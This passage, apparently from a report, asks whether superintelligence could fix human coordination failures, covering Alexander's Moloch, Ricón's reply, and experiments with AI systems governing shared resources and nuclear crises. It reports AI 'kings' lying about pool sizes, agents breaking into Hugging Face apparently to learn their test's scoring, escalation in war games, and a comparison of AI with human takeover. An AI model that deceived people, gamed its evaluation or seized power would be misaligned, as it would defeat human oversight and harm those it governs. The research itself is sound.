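Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change how they govern the world. At present, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there are always some people who would do great harm. Bostrom considers much more thorough policing and effective global governance as remedies. In an extreme version of such policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for signs that somebody is building a weapon. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such surveillance would be desirable overall.

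A government powerful enough to control these dangers could be worse than the dangers themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make a lasting totalitarian regime more likely, because there would be no foreign rivals to make it look bad or defeat it in war. A state able to watch everyone could prevent both terrorism and political opposition, including opposition to its own mistakes.

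Ostrom and her co-authors argue that when many communities try different rules side by side, any one of them can still fail, but they are much less likely to all fail disastrously. A single global authority would give up this protection. But diversity helps only when a failure stays local. If one careless laboratory could start a pandemic that kills most people, having 200 different national laboratory policies would make things worse, because the most careless policy would determine everyone's risk.

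New inventions, such as vaccines and better sensors, can also protect people against earlier ones, and governments have some choice about which to fund first. The urn image leaves this out, although Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies early. The objection weakens the hypothesis but does not refute it, because for some dangers no defence may arrive in time. An intelligence explosion would mean drawing balls much faster, and many people who worry about one think superintelligence could itself be a black ball.

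### Which mistakes people correct

Institutions do best when people can see the damage, the remedy is cheap and each country gains from acting even if others don't. Protecting the ozone layer met these conditions well. Fighting smallpox met them fairly well, since a country that vaccinated its people protected them whatever its neighbours did. But eradication required every country to succeed, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones. Governments can also manage a resource they compete for, as they have with tuna, at least when it is valuable and they can count it.

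Human institutions do worst when the harm comes later or falls on someone else, and when rivals worry about relative power. A country that cuts its emissions pays now, and the benefits go mostly to foreigners and people not yet born. A country that gives up warheads may become safer if others do the same, but less safe if they don't. Fast and cheap AI development resembles both cases, since a company gets most of the profits from going faster while everyone shares the risk, and no country wants its rival to get there first.

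A reliable system should also be able to correct its errors. People do correct them, though often late. The Newfoundland cod fishery took 32 years to reopen, and governments adopted the pandemic agreement only after millions of people had died. Corrections can also be reversed, as has happened with arms control. Governments have learned mostly from disasters that left them able to try again. The only evidence of how they would handle a mistake that allowed no second attempt is that they have so far avoided one, partly through luck.

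This record is a poor basis for confidence that people could handle an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't show that human government is hopeless or give any strong reason to think that civilisation will soon destroy itself without superintelligence. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning about the ozone layer to a treaty, even though almost everything was in their favour. If AI progress ran ten times as fast as it does today, 13 years would bring as much progress as 130 years at today's pace.

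## The argument that superintelligence could fix what humans govern badly

Perhaps the best argument for welcoming an intelligence explosion is that many of humanity's worst problems are coordination failures, which a superintelligence could fix. Governments that fail to agree on nuclear weapons or carbon emissions, for example, can usually describe an agreement that would leave them all better off, but they can't make sure that everyone would keep it. Better leaders don't solve these problems, because they face the same incentives as bad ones, and new technology often just gives people new ways to compete. A superintelligence that shared human values and could enforce agreements would change those incentives. If people are otherwise likely to ruin what they care about, an intelligence explosion may prevent that ruin rather than cause it. The argument assumes that the AI is aligned. Whether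 a misaligned one might also govern better than people is a separate question.

### Alexander's traps

The best-known version of this argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. Alexander, who took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, uses it for competitions in which people give up something they value to get ahead. Once everyone has given it up, nobody has an advantage and they are all worse off.

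One of the examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's pollution, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But if a farmer called Steve switches off his filter, he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than the $700 they earned when everyone used one, and the rest earn $300. Even then, nobody gains by switching a filter back on. The farmers try a voluntary pact, but one of them stays out and earns $999, and the others gradually follow, even though they all know the filters work.

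In a more extreme example, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help to kill anyone who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate these rules, but they obey because they expect the others to kill them if they don't. A new leader who proposed reform would also be killed.

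If such traps are common, we might expect life to be much worse than it is. Alexander gives four reasons why it isn't. People have spare resources, so they can make time for art and friendship without losing out to those who only compete. Physical limits also restrain competition, since a slave owner who never let slaves sleep would get less work out of them. Companies and politicians mostly win by giving customers and voters some of what they want. People also coordinate through governments, customs and friendships.

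Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints, so in his view the human baseline is bad and getting worse. Digital minds that copy themselves could use up any surplus. Drugs and robots get around the limits of the body. A company that replaces its workers with robots no longer has to offer anyone a decent job, and people without wages can't buy much, so it has little reason to value them as customers either. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument a decade later. Coordination fails against anything more powerful than everyone else combined.

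Alexander considers giving all power to a monarch, who could order every farmer to use a filter. But the monarch might turn out to be another Stalin, and would still have to compete with other countries. So he wants what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence that cares about human values and has no rivals anywhere.

This plan needs an intelligence explosion as well as a superintelligence. Alexander hopes that self-improvement will be so fast that one AI gets too far ahead for any other to catch up. If several got there together, he thinks we would be "super-doomed", because they would compete as the fish farmers do. There is some evidence for this effect from Batu El and James Zou, who borrowed Alexander's metaphor for a paper on competing AI agents. They found that language models trained to win over simulated customers and voters became more deceptive. The linguistics blog Language Log,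 in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, comments that the traps apply to AI agents exactly as they do to people. But a single AI without rivals is what people worried about concentrated power most want to prevent.

### What the superintelligence would have to do

Keeping the filters on the lake running doesn't take superhuman intelligence. An inspector who could detect when a farmer had switched off a filter and fine them $300 a month would be enough, because switching it off gains the farmer only $299.

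Intelligence may not be the main thing missing from international agreements. Governments can hire competent inspectors, but they refuse to give an outside body real power over themselves, and it isn't obvious why they would give that power to an AI. They might trust an AI more if rivals built it together and examined it first, whereas they may suspect international officials of favouring their own countries. A superintelligence might also catch cheats that human inspectors would miss, or think of deals that no diplomat would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination" among the possible benefits.

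But examining an AI well enough to trust it with such power is most of the alignment problem. And if governments still refused it that power, the AI could rule them only by force, which would be an AI takeover even if everyone was better off afterwards.

It also matters whose superintelligence it is, because the people an aligned AI serves may not intend to help everyone else. If Steve owned one, it might help him run his farm without a filter while making sure the others kept theirs. An AI that serves one side of a dispute makes that side stronger, which may end the dispute without making the result fairer. Alexander's Gardener would have to care about people in general. Such an AI is harder to build than one that obeys its owner, and the owner may not want it.

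### Ricón's reply

In a reply on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes too much selfishness and overlooks how often people make rules for themselves. In the country with the electric shocks, he says, somebody would tell their family over dinner that the system was absurd. Because families don't usually kill their own members, they would agree to ignore the rule among themselves and then talk to friends they trusted, and the agreement would spread until hardly anyone enforced the rule. Ricón accepts that this might not work somewhere like North Korea, where the government controls what people know.

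For the lake, Ricón proposes a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 farmers sign it, after which a court can fine anyone who switches off a filter. If one farmer refuses, everyone earns nothing, so a farmer can no longer stay out and let the others pay for clean water. Each farmer signs because signing earns them $700 instead of nothing.

One stubborn farmer could still refuse to sign until the others paid. If each of them paid $100, that farmer would earn $100,600 a month and the others $600 each. Ricón would let the courts decide whether anyone had a right to pollute in the first place. But if enough farmers held out for money, there might be no deal.

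Alexander could accept Ricón's contract as a solution and call it government, since he thinks government is essentially agreements and a way to enforce them. Both writers rely on an outside enforcer and disagree mainly about whether the world needs a single one. No court can compel every country to keep its promises, so the contract is least useful for arms control and carbon emissions, where failure could do the most harm.

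Ricón also suggests that Alexander's problems would look much less serious if people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. The farmers on the lake would still pollute it, though. A farmer who switches off a filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If the farmer values other people's money 5% as much as their own, that loss counts as only about $50. They would have to value it about 30% as much to leave the filter on. But 5% is enough whenever the harm to others is more than 20 times the private gain. That could easily be true of a reckless AI experiment, though the people running it would hold back only if they believed in the danger.

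Ricón's stronger argument is that people usually deal with one another more than once. Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Ricón cites an experiment by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange in which real prisoners often cooperated. Repeating the game makes cooperation easier still. Suppose two AI companies each earn $3 million a month while both keep a safety agreement, and $1 million a month once it has broken down. A company that cheats earns $5 million that month, but the agreement then ends for good. Cheating gains $2 million now and loses $2 million in every later month, so keeping the agreement earns more if the companies expect to continue dealing with each other for more than one further month.

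In a race to superintelligence, a company that broke an agreement might win outright, leaving the other no chance to retaliate. If so, fear of retaliation, the usual reason for keeping agreements, would disappear when keeping them mattered most.

Ricón was writing around the end of 2015, and events since then have partly supported him. He expected technologies such as solar power to help with climate change, and they have. This is a problem for Alexander's side, because cheap solar power changed the incentives behind a coordination failure. But Ricón also thought countries were moving away from arms races, and the recent decline of nuclear arms control counts against that.

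Ricón also complains that Alexander mixes up problems with different causes. People sometimes do harmful things because they don't understand the consequences, and sometimes because they understand them but gain anyway. Better scientific advice might have helped save Newfoundland's cod, for example, and AI could give such advice without ruling anyone. Only the problems that remain after everyone understands them need an enforcer.

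Ricón wants many overlapping institutions, each set up by the people who share a resource, instead of what he calls an "AI mastermind". Ostrom's findings support this for pastures and irrigation canals, though much less for the atmosphere. Ricón admits that setting up these institutions would be difficult, but thinks it would be a bit easier than building a superintelligence and making it benevolent. He also concedes that terrorism with nuclear or biological weapons might require global governance, and he doesn't claim to know how people would cope with a badly designed superintelligence. His optimism is therefore mostly about the world before an intelligence explosion.

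### The same institutions would build the AI

If people govern too badly to manage fisheries, they may also govern too badly to build a superintelligence safely. Managers at AI companies would decide how long to test it, knowing that a rival might release its own first. A poor human record therefore increases the need for a superintelligence's help, but also the risk that the help will go wrong.

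Poor governance doesn't have to lead to failed alignment, because institutions that are bad at reaching agreements can be good at engineering, as they were with the COVID-19 vaccines. If alignment turns out to be an engineering problem that can be solved without much expense or delay, companies might solve it despite poor governance. If it requires every leading company to give up years of progress, the failures of arms control are a better guide than the success of the vaccines.

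Several companies are racing to build one generation of AI after another, and any of them could make a fatal mistake. This weakens one reply that supporters of the argument can make, which is that people would have to get superintelligence right only once, whereas they have to avoid destroying themselves every year. The reply would be good if one careful team were building one system.

Solving alignment might not be enough either. Häggström argues in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* that a world without human labour has a chance of going well only if governments adopt major redistributive policies well in advance. An aligned superintelligence could presumably design such policies quickly, but its owners would have to want them, and by then nobody might be able to make the owners share.

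### The comparison with corporations

Grace takes the standard argument that AI will destroy everything of value and replaces the AI with a corporation. Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals people would want it to have, and one that pursued only revenue might serve the public for a while and harm it after gaining enough influence. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By this reasoning, corporations should be about to take control of the future and ruin it, but few people think they are.

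The argument must therefore be missing something. Grace mentions, for example, that the people who make up corporations may be able to restrain them, or that corporations may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Anyone who fears AI more than corporations should be able to say which difference between them justifies the greater fear.

The good behaviour of corporations is weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe, because corporations depend on people in ways that a superintelligence might not. A company can't do much without employees, and some of them will refuse to commit crimes or will report them. It also hires from the same population as its rivals and regulators, so it can't be vastly cleverer than all of them. A superintelligence could do its own work, and it could be vastly cleverer than its rivals and regulators.

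It is better evidence that human checks work. Courts can fine a company or break it up, and customers can go elsewhere. These checks can be very slow. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts warned about it almost immediately, but drivers in Algeria, the last country to sell it, could buy it until 2021. Even so, companies richer than many countries mostly obey laws that cost them money.

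People who consider human government hopeless therefore can't take much comfort from the comparison with corporations. If laws and courts keep corporations under control, human government works better than these people think. If corporations are safe only because they are slow and divided, their record has little bearing on a superintelligence that is neither. The comparison also counts against Alexander's plan, because corporations have been tolerable while they needed people and had rivals, and the Gardener would have no rivals and wouldn't need anyone.

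### What a poor baseline can prove

Suppose we rate a future with a good superintelligence at 100 and one that a bad superintelligence destroys at 0. Someone who rates the future under human government at 80 should want an intelligence explosion only if its chance of going well is above 80%. If they lower that rating to 40 because of the history of wars and ruined fisheries, they should accept any chance above 40%. To that extent the argument is valid, since expecting less of human government lowers the chance of success needed to justify an explosion.

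A record of human failures doesn't show that superintelligence would do better. The chance that superintelligence would go well depends on facts about AI and the people building it. The record contains few facts about AI, and what it shows about the builders is mostly discouraging. Suppose the record lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that human government goes well from above 60% to somewhere between 30% and 50%. If the reader had put the chance for superintelligence at 60%, the same record should probably lower that too. If it falls to 50%, going ahead now looks better than human government, although it looked worse before. If it falls to 30%, going ahead still looks worse. Critics of human government have to show that their evidence lowers the estimate for human government by more than it lowers the estimate for superintelligence.

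The argument would hold if humanity had almost no chance of a good future without superintelligence, since any real chance would then be an improvement. Alexander comes close to claiming this when he predicts that competition will eventually destroy everything people value. But if that destruction is centuries away, it is a reason to build a good superintelligence at some point, and there is plenty of time to learn how. Alexander has since supported short, carefully chosen pauses in AI development.

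The businessman Elon Musk has made a similar argument about the US national debt. In February 2026, he predicted that the country would certainly go bankrupt without AI and robots, and that "nothing else will solve the national debt" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune later reported that the debt had reached $39.5 trillion by July. Even if Musk is right that nothing else would work, AI might not work either. Faster growth would bring in more tax, but politicians would still win votes by spending money and leaving the debt to their successors. Alexander's own point about incentives is a good reason to doubt that growth alone would fix the debt.

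Bostrom makes a related point about death in a passage that segyges quotes. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. Like Musk's prediction, this describes how bad the baseline is, but not how likely AI is to improve on it.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, because medical research can continue without superintelligence and people can take the time to build it properly. Governments might bungle the delay, but the objection's logic is right. An explosion has to be better than the best alternative people could realistically achieve, which may not be the way they govern now. Suppose an explosion that goes well rates 100 and one that goes badly rates 0. If today's institutions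 rate 40 but a slowdown would rate 60, even allowing for likely blunders, then the explosion needs a better than 60% chance of going well, rather than 40%.

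## Experiments on AI systems as governors

Nobody can test how a superintelligence would govern, but researchers have given existing AI systems small things to manage, such as a pool of money or a simulated lake. In most of these experiments the AI systems govern only one another, but the most informative one put an AI in charge of people.

### An AI that manages a shared pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four people share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager divides some or all of the pool among the players, and each player chooses how much of their share to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units, and once it is empty it stays empty. The players earn real money for what they keep.

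If the manager hands out the full pool of 200 units, the players have to return about 71% of the units to refill it. Together they can keep 57 units a round for as long as the game lasts, or keep all 200 at once and get nothing afterwards. If the manager treats everyone alike, a selfish player does best by keeping everything they receive while the other three refill the pool.

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups for 40 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Forty groups played under each of four managers. Three managers were fixed formulas. One divided the pool equally, one divided it in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and one was a half-and-half mixture of the two. The fourth manager was an AI. To train it, the researchers recorded several hundred earlier games and built neural networks that imitated the players. The AI then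 practised on these artificial players until it found the way of dividing the pool that gave them the highest total earnings.

Under equal shares, people soon stopped returning much, and only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still in. Under the mixture, 30% did. Proportional shares kept the pool going in 60% of games, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards and so had nothing to return.

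The AI's players earned about 150% more than players under proportional shares, the best of the formulas. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under proportional shares. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of the AI's games, and in more than half of those games, all four players were still in at the end.

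When the pool was low, the AI gave the most to the players who returned the most, and when the pool was nearly full, it shared more equally. If players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. The irrigators and herders Ostrom studied also started with mild penalties.

The researchers then turned these habits into a formula simple enough to explain. It divides a fraction of the pool equally, (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool, and gives out the rest in proportion to what each player returned. The equal part is therefore all of a full pool of 200 units, about a third of a pool of 190, and almost none of a pool of 150. New groups earned about as much under this formula as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. Players under a later, retrained AI earned somewhat more than under the formula,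 but less equally.

Players clearly preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The vote wasn't quite fair, because the researchers had explained how the formula worked but had said only that the AI aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Still, a government that used an AI nobody could explain would have the same problem. Koster and colleagues hope such systems will help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers", and their formula is a good example, since people could apply it without AI.

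The communities Ostrom studied protected their resources by talking to one another and making rules, but the players in this experiment could do neither. In earlier laboratory games, groups cooperated more when they could talk or vote to exclude free riders. The AI beat three simple formulas, but nobody knows whether it would beat a group of people who could organise themselves. A fair test would compare it with such a group and with a human manager, which this experiment also lacked.

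The result doesn't seem to be due to players' unfamiliarity with the game. When 80 new groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under proportional shares. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) tested a similar AI on networks in which each player belongs to several overlapping pools. Cooperation fell almost to zero under equal shares and stayed at about half under proportional shares, but rose to nearly 100% under the AI. The players were programs that changed their behaviour according to a fixed formula, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way.

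### Language models that share a resource

An AI trained to divide a pool can do only that, but language models can also negotiate and propose rules, which makes them more like citizens or politicians. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which copies of a language model share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute, and talk between rounds. Most models took too much and destroyed the resource. Even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The models usually failed because they didn't work out where their choices would lead over several rounds.

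Language models can do better than this when they all have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left in the pool doubled each round, up to $120. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. Some of these models are hardly newer than GovSim, so part of the improvement probably comes from the simpler game.

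Borah then made one copy a "king", who chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, and could take everything left. GPT-5's pool now collapsed after about four rounds on average and never lasted all 12. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by 73%. It fell by 87% when the king could also announce a false figure for the size of the pool. Borah checked the announced figures for six of the models, and they were false in 108 of 115 rounds.

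Misunderstanding the game was not the main reason for these collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could take without harming the pool, but as king it took 96% of what was left and ruined the pool almost immediately. The word "king" doesn't seem to be the cause either, since calling the king "Agent D" made no real difference for the two models Borah tried.

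Borah could also compare the AI kings with human ones, because James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had 19 groups of people play the same game once in 2011. The human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of Borah's game, o3 took $12.60, GPT-4o $17.40, GPT-5 $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini $72.60. The AI kings had more reason to hold back, because they had eleven more rounds to earn from while the people played only one round. A model that took as much as a person was therefore arguably greedier.

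The comparison also needs some caution because one of Borah's figures can't be right. Borah reports that the other three players left the human kings an average of $13.41 in the pool, but three players who may each take at most $30 from $120 must leave at least $30.

### Laws, elections and scarcity

AI agents might do better if they could make their own laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five copies of a model fished a lake for 12 rounds. Each copy needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. After each catch, the copies could propose a law written as a short computer program, see what it did in a trial run, and vote on it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each.

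When fish were plentiful, 75% of the groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that couldn't. Rehm made several such comparisons, and after allowing for that, the difference could be due to chance. In the harshest version, where the lake could eventually support only four of the five agents, 2.5% of the groups that could make laws succeeded, and none of the others did.

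Agents often drafted a law that would have reduced demand by expelling someone, but then voted it down. Laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the trial run named the agent who would be expelled. Rehm then held many votes on slightly different versions of one law. It passed 8% of the time when the trial run named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

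Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate in the harshest version to only 15%, which may be chance. Extra reasoning before each decision raised it to 27.5%, mainly because the agents expelled members more readily. Having some savings in the treasury raised the rate by the same amount, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents survived, because they voted to share the savings. Rehm had no human group for comparison, and people might also refuse to expel a neighbour. Still, the result is some evidence against the hope that AI would make the hard choices that human politicians avoid.

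Scarcity also caused trouble in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which four copies of one model drew electricity from a shared reserve. The models tested were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Each copy was told to keep its own supply going and could not communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve as long as renewable energy could cover demand. When demand exceeded that supply by 20%, they drained the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which left them with less electricity later.

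The researchers calculated that, under the same conditions, even purely self-interested agents could have kept the reserve going if they gave enough weight to later rounds. So these agents were harming themselves as well as one another. But they had no instruction to protect the reserve and no way to agree on limits, so the experiment shows only how they act without institutions, not whether they could build them.

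*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a GovSim fishery. Groups of eight or 20 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, elected a leader in each of six rounds from four candidates who ranged from altruistic to competitive. The leader proposed a policy but couldn't force anyone to follow it. On average, groups with elected leaders lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders.

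In the main GPT-4o runs, no leaderless group lasted all six rounds, while 63% of the groups with elections did. Groups with a permanent leader instructed to care about the whole group did even better, with 90% surviving. Groups with a permanent competitive leader lasted little more than one round, because that leader took about 35 units of fish when a sustainable share was about six. Permanent rule therefore worked better than elections under the best leader and far worse under the worst, which is roughly the usual argument for being able to vote rulers out. The agents tended to elect the less selfish candidates, but this may have been easier than in real life because the researchers had written each candidate's character into its instructions.

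### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

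All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times a random accident built into the game had made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It would have seemed cautious to anyone who saw only the games without a deadline.

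*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording and repeating every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, but each chose a strike in fewer than 2%.

Payne's models had more chances to use the weapons, which explains part of the difference. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of separate decisions would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long, which is still far below the rates Payne found. The rest may come from the contest itself, because escalating could help a model win territory and every game had a winner.

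The models' advice also varied between runs and between countries. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since their military doctrines differ. But it is hard to defend an adviser, let alone a ruler, that answers identical questions differently.

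The models were not obviously better than human governments at arms control, where governments have done especially badly. Gemini declined to cooperate in 69% of answers, and ERNIE, the most cooperative model, agreed to cooperate in 59%. The models could only choose to cooperate or not, which may have made them look less cooperative than they were. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" on a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as human negotiators often do.

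Neither study had human players. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national-security experts, but their simulated crisis between the United States and China had no nuclear options. Payne writes that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but they have much more to lose than anyone playing a game, so their record isn't a fair comparison either.

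Simple changes can make the models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of a 2024 war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. They used one small model, Mistral 7B, and scored how far its actions escalated the conflict. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. This is encouraging for people who want to use such models as advisers, but it also means that someone could probably make them more aggressive just as easily.

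### Helping people reach agreement

AI can also help people govern without deciding anything for them. Faulkner and colleagues mention the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafts a statement that it predicts the group will support. The members criticise the draft and the AI revises it.

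More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements on the group's behalf, and participants preferred the AI's version 56% of the time. Group members' opinions moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

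Fifty-six per cent is a modest win, and the human writers were not professional mediators. The AI also didn't check whether what people wrote was true. A shared statement can clear up misunderstandings but can't make rival countries disarm. Still, the people in these experiments kept the final say and could have rejected a bad statement from the AI.

### From small games to a superintelligence

Only a few of these studies compared AI with people, and none compared an AI ruler with a working human government.

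| Study | What the AI did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Divided a pool among people | No human managers; people played under fixed formulas |
| Oin and colleagues | Divided pools among simulated players | None |
| Piatti and colleagues | Shared a resource | None |
| Borah | Shared a pool, with or without a dominant agent | 19 human kings, first round only |
| Rehm | Wrote and voted on laws | None |
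| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Drew on an energy reserve | None; the researchers calculated ideal results |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Elected leaders | None |
| Payne | Led countries in nuclear crises | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear policies | None |
| Elbaum and Panter | Led countries in a war game | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Chose actions in a US–China crisis | National-security experts |
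| Tessler and colleagues | Drafted statements of agreement | Human mediators |

Most of the language models were small or already outdated by late 2026, so their failures may not be permanent. A more capable model should be better at predicting how many fish will be left next year, but it is less clear that it would take fewer of them. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's pool survived all 12 rounds in every run of the basic king game and GPT-5's never did. Five runs per model are weak evidence of a general trend, but they do show that a more capable model doesn't always govern better.

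The AI's goal seems to have mattered more. Koster's AI had the goal of maximising the players' total earnings, with no earnings of its own, and it governed fairly well. The kings collected earnings for themselves and mostly governed badly. This supports the hope that an aligned superintelligence could manage shared resources, but the games make alignment look easier than it is. The players' welfare was measured by a number that the researchers could tell the AI to maximise, and nobody has such a number for a country.

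The experiments also provide little evidence about reliability. Koster's AI did much better than the formulas on average, but the pool still ran out in 35% of its games. After a failure, researchers can start again with 200 units, which would not be possible if the pool were the world's food supply. Even if an AI had kept the pool going in all 40 games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

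Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one of Rehm's tests, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A superintelligence might be much less sensitive to wording. If it weren't, whoever wrote its instructions would have great power, perhaps without knowing what a given sentence would do.

A game also can't show how an AI would behave once people were unable to overrule it. The king game comes closest, since nobody in the game could stop the king from emptying the pool, but the researcher could still switch everything off. An aligned AI might also fail some of these experiments because of an oddly worded prompt, just as a misaligned one might pass them.

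## Whether AI acting on its own values would be worse than human rule

If alignment fails, an AI might take control and govern by its own values. The alternative might be a dictator who used AI to seize power, and it isn't obvious that this person would rule better than the AI. Most people nonetheless assume that rule by the AI would be worse than any human government.

### Davidson's comparison

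In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human dictator would be worse than an AI that took power. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it. Everyday life still does, because nobody can watch other people all the time or see their thoughts. Developers reward AI for being helpful and honest, and they can monitor what it does and even some of its reasoning. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

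People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average. They tend to be self-obsessed and callous, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might take everything people have, but it would have no reason to torture them out of spite. Davidson allows that a dictator whom nobody could threaten might become less cruel, since much cruelty is a way of keeping power.

He also thinks that an AI able to take over the world would be too clever to make very damaging mistakes, such as mishandling a threat or a dangerous invention. A human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid the same mistakes, so this argument counts only against rulers who ignore that advice.

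The weakest part of the case is that it extrapolates from the chatbots of early 2025. Davidson expects later systems to do most of their training on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward success but not kindness. This might give an AI a drive to finish on time or use resources well, and an AI that ruled the world by such drives might produce little that people value. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was scored, fit this worry quite well. Davidson suggests training programming agents in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, where developers would sometimes rate how the agents treated these people.

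### Comparing only those who would seize power

The average AI may never try to take over, so we have to compare the AIs that would seize power with the people who would. Both groups probably have worse values than usual. If AI values vary more widely than human ones, the AIs that would seize power can be worse than the people who would, even if the average AI is kinder than the average person.

Suppose we give every possible ruler a score for how good the world would be under them. The scores of people follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. AIs average 60, but their standard deviation is 30 because nobody knows much about the values of future AI. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below 30 would seize power given the chance. About 2% of people and 16% of AIs would do so. Those people score 26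 on average and those AIs score 14, even though AIs score higher overall.

Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects other people's rights, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A kind but unrestrained AI might take over to do good. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach restraint, but weaker evidence that they had failed to teach kindness.

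We can add this to the example by supposing that the 2% of people and 16% of AIs who seize power are those with the least restraint. If restraint were uncorrelated with score, the AIs that took over would still average 60 and the people 50. If the correlation were 0.3, the AIs would average 46 and the people 43. People would average higher only if the correlation were above about 0.45. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real correlation, so the selection effect doesn't settle which takeover would be worse.

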